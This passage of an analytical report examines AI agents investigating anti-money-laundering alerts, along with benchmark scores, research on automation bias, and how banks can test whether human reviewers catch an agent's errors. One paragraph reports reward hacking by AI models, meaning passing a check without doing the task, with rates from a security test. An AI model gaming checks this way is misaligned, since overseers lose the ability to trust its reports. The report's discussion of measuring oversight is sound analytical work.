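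Bretton's own descriptions of what it leaves to people also differ. When it launched a product for complex cases in February 2026, Bretton AI (2026) wrote that level 2 investigations, which follow an escalation, need an experienced investigator's judgement. Yet Bretton AI's *AI agents for financial crime compliance* advertises "Full L1 & L2 Automation". The company also reviews alerts for clients as a service, and Bretton AI's *AI-native managed services for AML* describes team leaders who each manage about ten human analysts. A bank that buys this service pays for people as well as software, so the service's results can't show how well the software would do alone.

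### If the scores rise quickly

A score of 43% is a weak basis for a case for human compliance officers, because models may surpass it within a year. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest test of cyberattack skills. The test took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Yet GPT-6 Astra passed only 34% of Bretton's cases. This gap suggests that the model struggles with AML less from a lack of general ability than from a lack of training in what banks expect of decisions and records, which developers can provide.

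AI models have already improved at tracing crypto. Fu and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with three older GPT-5.6 models on the Bybit case. All four encountered only about 1 to 2% of the relevant transfers, but Astra reported 52% of those it encountered, while the older models reported less than 5%.

If a model passed all 79 of Bretton's cases next year, a bank would have a strong reason to let it investigate ordinary alerts, after a trial on the bank's own customers and with people rechecking a sample. The bank would find it hard to justify paying hundreds of analysts to do the same work more slowly. The result would remove the usual objection that software lacks the skill for first-line investigation, along with much of the argument from qualifications.

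A perfect score would mean only that the model agreed with the analysts who set the answers. If a benchmark used bunq's closed files as its answers, a model would have to clear the flower trader, as bunq did, to get a perfect score.

The model could also learn to produce a good record without doing a good investigation. AI developers call this reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task being checked. TechRadar reported that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. At the higher rate, an agent that handled 10,690 alerts would do it on about 440 of them, though the rate in AML work could be quite different. To detect this, testers would have to compare the record with what the agent looked up.

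Tests of this kind don't cover several of the compliance officer's problems. An investigator who judged every alert correctly would still miss every suspicious payment that never raised one. A benchmark also has no correct answer for how many innocent customers a bank should inconvenience to stop one more launderer, and a high score doesn't make a model answerable for its decisions.

MoneyGram's Fraud Department told Haider which Canadian outlets were the worst and recommended closures, so it would have scored well on a test of escalation. A perfect AI model would have sent him much the same spreadsheet, and the sales department would have raised the same objection.

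## What happens when people review a machine's recommendations

A bank that lets an AI agent investigate alerts will usually promise that a person checks the agent's conclusions. How much protection this provides depends on how people respond to those conclusions. The best-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. In experiments, professionals have also rejected good advice, or worked faster with a machine's help without catching any more crime.

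### Fraud analysts with and without a score

The experiment closest to alert review involved three professional fraud analysts and real payments. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large online retailer whose software approves orders that look safe, rejects very risky ones and leaves the rest to people. For each condition, the analysts approved, declined or escalated 500 of the payments left to people. They first saw only the payment's details, such as the addresses and the card's history. They then also saw the model's risk score, and later the score with a list of the six facts that had influenced it most. The researchers tried three methods of producing this list.

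| What the analysts saw | Seconds per payment | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 79 | 77% | 49% | 19% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 51 | 82% | 49% | 12% | 2.2% |
| Details, score and explanation | 58–67 | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 2.6–3.2% |

With the score, the analysts worked faster and wrongly rejected fewer legitimate payments, but they still missed half the fraud. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, so approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time. The analysts were right less often than that in every condition.

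The explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. The fall in fraud caught could be due to chance, but the analysts were more confident. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the details alone, 24% with the score and 27 to 36% with an explanation. When the researchers used irrelevant facts as the explanation, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp, the analysts recognised that the information was poor but didn't escalate more cases. All three analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain in speed.

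An earlier experiment with the same analysts had a different result. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. Seeing the score made the analysts 25% faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about as good as tossing a coin. With 200 payments per condition, the fall might be due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic mix hurt the analysts, who expected fraud to be rarer. A bank that tests its reviewers on cases where half the customers are launderers may therefore learn little about how they handle an ordinary day's alerts.

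### Lenders and recruiters who ignored good advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a much larger experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a loan or a job 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

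About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the rest received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of AI they were using.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

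The advice still influenced the professionals. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Their scepticism lost them money but did not keep the discrimination out of their decisions. In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

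The closest AML equivalent is deciding whether to accept a customer. A reviewer there may find discrimination even harder to spot, because ties to a high-risk country can be a legitimate reason for closer checks.

### AML staff with AI assistants

Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, reviewed the literature and found few studies of how AML professionals interact with AI. In one of the few, the master's thesis *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) tested 52 AML employees of a bank in Georgia, who each did two tasks by hand and two with a language model. The four tasks were to review a contract in Slovak, summarise a company from a Russian document, search for bad press about a company and check the background of someone who wanted an account.

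With the model, the average time per task fell from 28.5 minutes to 13.8, and accuracy rose from 78% to 84%. Employees who took longer with the model tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.44), perhaps because they were checking its answers. When employees worked by hand, there was no clear link between time and accuracy. Those who were happier with a task they did by hand had usually done it better, but with the model, satisfaction was almost unrelated to accuracy. If this holds more widely, a reviewer's feeling that a case went well is a poor guide to accuracy when AI has done the work.

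The thesis calls for some caution because its abstract describes two separate groups and five tasks, while its methods chapter describes the design above. It also tested whether AI helps people read documents, and did not test whether employees would catch a wrong recommendation.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which participants looked for errors in the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they read a log of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

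*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial in which 14 analysts at two provincial securities bureaus looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Those who received AI-written evidence reports detected 28 percentage points more of the true cases than the others and worked 43% faster, with no significant difference in false alarms. The trial was small and tested the researchers' own tool. But the reports gave evidence on each of a company's claims, whereas the fraud analysts got a list of facts that had affected a score. An AML agent should probably also show its reviewer the payments and documents behind each statement.

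In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, three analysts spent a month using a system that detects money mules and explains its alerts. Over 89% of its alerts proved useful, compared with 61% under the older rules. The analysts themselves probably judged which alerts were useful. If so, persuasive explanations, as well as better detection, could have raised the figure.

### How far the findings carry over

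Reviewing card fraud alerts is the best comparison for reviewing AML alerts, because in both cases analysts look at payment data, most customers are innocent and the choice is much the same. But cardholders complain when they notice a strange charge, so fraud analysts can eventually find out whether they were right. AML analysts seldom find out, so they have less chance to learn which of the machine's recommendations to distrust and are probably worse at recognizing them.

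*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and stronger among online workers who are paid to finish quickly and have no stake in the answer. AML analysts' expertise should make them less prone to the bias, but a bank that judges them by the number of alerts they clear gives them much the same incentive to work quickly as the online workers have.

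The lending and hiring results apply less well to AML. Those professionals chose between two strangers on six characteristics, with a few euros at stake, while an AML analyst can ask for documents and may fear a penalty for missing a launderer. That fear could lead analysts to overrule an agent's recommendation to close a case, or to follow it so that they can cite it later. Nobody seems to have tested which is more common.

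### Seven minutes or 84 seconds

Suppose a bank has ten analysts who each work 420 minutes a day, or 4,200 minutes in total. If they investigate 600 alerts themselves, they have 7 minutes for each. If an agent investigates instead and they review its 3,000 recommendations, they have 84 seconds for each.

Even 7 minutes is short compared with the 20 minutes per alert that *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes in its workload estimates. At 20 minutes each, the ten analysts could handle 210 alerts a day, and handling 3,000 a day would take about 143 analysts. The fraud analysts needed only 51 seconds per case when they had a score, but each case was a single purchase, and they missed half the fraud.

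The agent's errors also limit how many suspicious cases the bank catches. Suppose 1,000 suspicious cases reach the agent and it wrongly closes 80 of them. If reviewers catch a quarter of those errors, the bank still misses 60 cases. It would miss the same number without reviewers if the agent wrongly closed only 60.

Wrong closures are also hard to find because they are rare. If about 6.5% of alerts are real, as in the earlier example of a monitoring system, the 1,000 suspicious cases come with about 14,300 innocent ones. If the agent correctly closes every innocent case, about one closure in 180 is wrong. An analyst who reads 300 closures a day would see one or two wrong ones, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. At 84 seconds each, reading all the closures takes about 335 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each of the 20 wrong closures caught.

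More time helps reviewers only if they can see the information the agent used. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. If an agent's summary of bunq's flower trader left out the Moscow company, it could still read well, and the reviewer would have to check the payments to notice the omission.

### Testing whether the review is real

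A bank can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by putting cases with known wrong recommendations into the ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such tests, using either invented cases or old ones. For old cases, someone with enough time and resources first has to establish the right answer, and the bank then compares that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

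If reviewers catch 25 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 17 and 34%. That range is narrow enough for the bank to conclude that its review is weak. The planted cases have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, since a reviewer who spots a misspelled name may still accept a bad explanation for €4 million. The bank also has to remove the planted cases before anyone reports a fictitious customer to the authorities.

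A bank that replaces the reviewers with a second AI still needs this test. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an Anthropic model checked AI-written financial summaries that contained planted errors. It could look up one line of a company's accounts, and it caught about a third of the errors. The experiment didn't test people, but a bank could copy the method to measure how many more errors its analysts catch when they can open more of the file.

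Override rates are easier to collect but much easier to misread. Two teams could each overturn 2% of those 14,300 or so closures, or about 287, with one team catching 70 of the 80 wrong closures and the other catching 5. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode the AI constantly, which would have looked like healthy independence, but most of them lost money by doing so. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes American judges who often overrode a risk tool's advice to release defendants, which kept more people in jail. An override rate becomes useful once the bank also knows how many of the overrides were right.

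Experienced analysts, like the trainees in the earlier proposal, can also decide some cases before they see the machine's answer, so that it can't steer them. This takes up time the agent was supposed to save, so a bank can do it only for a share of cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends reserving a proportion of decisions for people. Those cases show how well the analysts do unaided, which the bank must know to tell whether the agent has made them better or worse.

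Finally, the bank can reopen a random sample of closed alerts, such as the 300 suggested earlier for automatic closures. If careful reviewers find no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% (3 divided by the sample size). But in the example, 1% of closures would be about 143 cases, more than the 80 the agent got wrong, and a sample of 300 would contain none of those 80 about one time in five. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the bank would need a sample of 3,000 with no errors.

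If reviewers recognise only a quarter of the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 closed cases puts an upper limit of about 4% on the estimated error rate. The people who reopen cases therefore need enough time to review each one properly. At 20 minutes each, 300 cases take 100 hours, less than a third of the time the ten analysts would spend skimming every closure.

### Should a person review every case?

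Human review can make results worse. In the example, the agent correctly escalates 920 of the 1,000 suspicious cases. If reviewers catch 20 of the cases it missed but wrongly close 5% of its correct escalations, or 46 cases, the bank misses 106 suspicious cases instead of 80. Review increases the number of missed cases whenever reviewers wrongly close more than about 2% of the correct escalations.

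Experiments suggest this problem is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another on classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

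Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across studies, so other differences between the experiments may explain it.

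It is unknown whether AML alerts are more like hotel reviews or birds, because L1 AML Bench has no score for a second group of human analysts. A bank could find out by testing its analysts, its agent and the two together on the same cases. The answer may change with each new model, so human review that improves results this year could harm them next year.

Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Training doesn't remove automation bias, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. The promise of oversight then makes a poor system look safe, and when the system fails, the person overseeing it gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although the department had chosen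 the technology. An analyst who has 84 seconds per case could be blamed just as easily.

The main reply is that review has purposes other than accuracy. When a bank refuses a customer, the customer needs someone who can listen to new facts and change the decision, and someone at the bank has to take responsibility for it. Reviewing decisions only when customers complain isn't always enough, because people may not know that a machine decided about them, as the EU's data protection supervisor points out (EDPS, 2025).

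This is a good argument for human review of refusals, account closures and long holds on payments. It is much weaker for closed alerts, because the customer is happy to be left alone and the victims of the crime never hear of the alert, so nobody is in a position to contest the closure. Reviewing closed alerts is worth doing only if it catches mistakes. Approving a closure with a hurried click doesn't make the reviewer more responsible in a useful sense. The person who approved the agent and saw the results of the planted-error tests has far more control over what it misses than the reviewer does.

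Green instead proposes requiring institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review. Banks could give their regulator this evidence by showing how often reviewers catch the system's mistakes. Public review suits banks less, because publishing details of what a system misses would help launderers.

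*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people handle those that are high-impact, irreversible, unusual or uncertain. A closed alert is technically reversible because the bank can reopen it, but the money may be gone by then. It therefore makes more sense to divide the work by the risk of the customer and the payment. With the same 4,200 minutes, the ten analysts could spend 20 minutes on each of the 200 riskiest recommendations and use the remaining 200 minutes to reopen ten random closures, which would give them a sample of 300 after 30 working days. The bank would have to be willing to say that no person looks at the other 2,790 recommendations each day.
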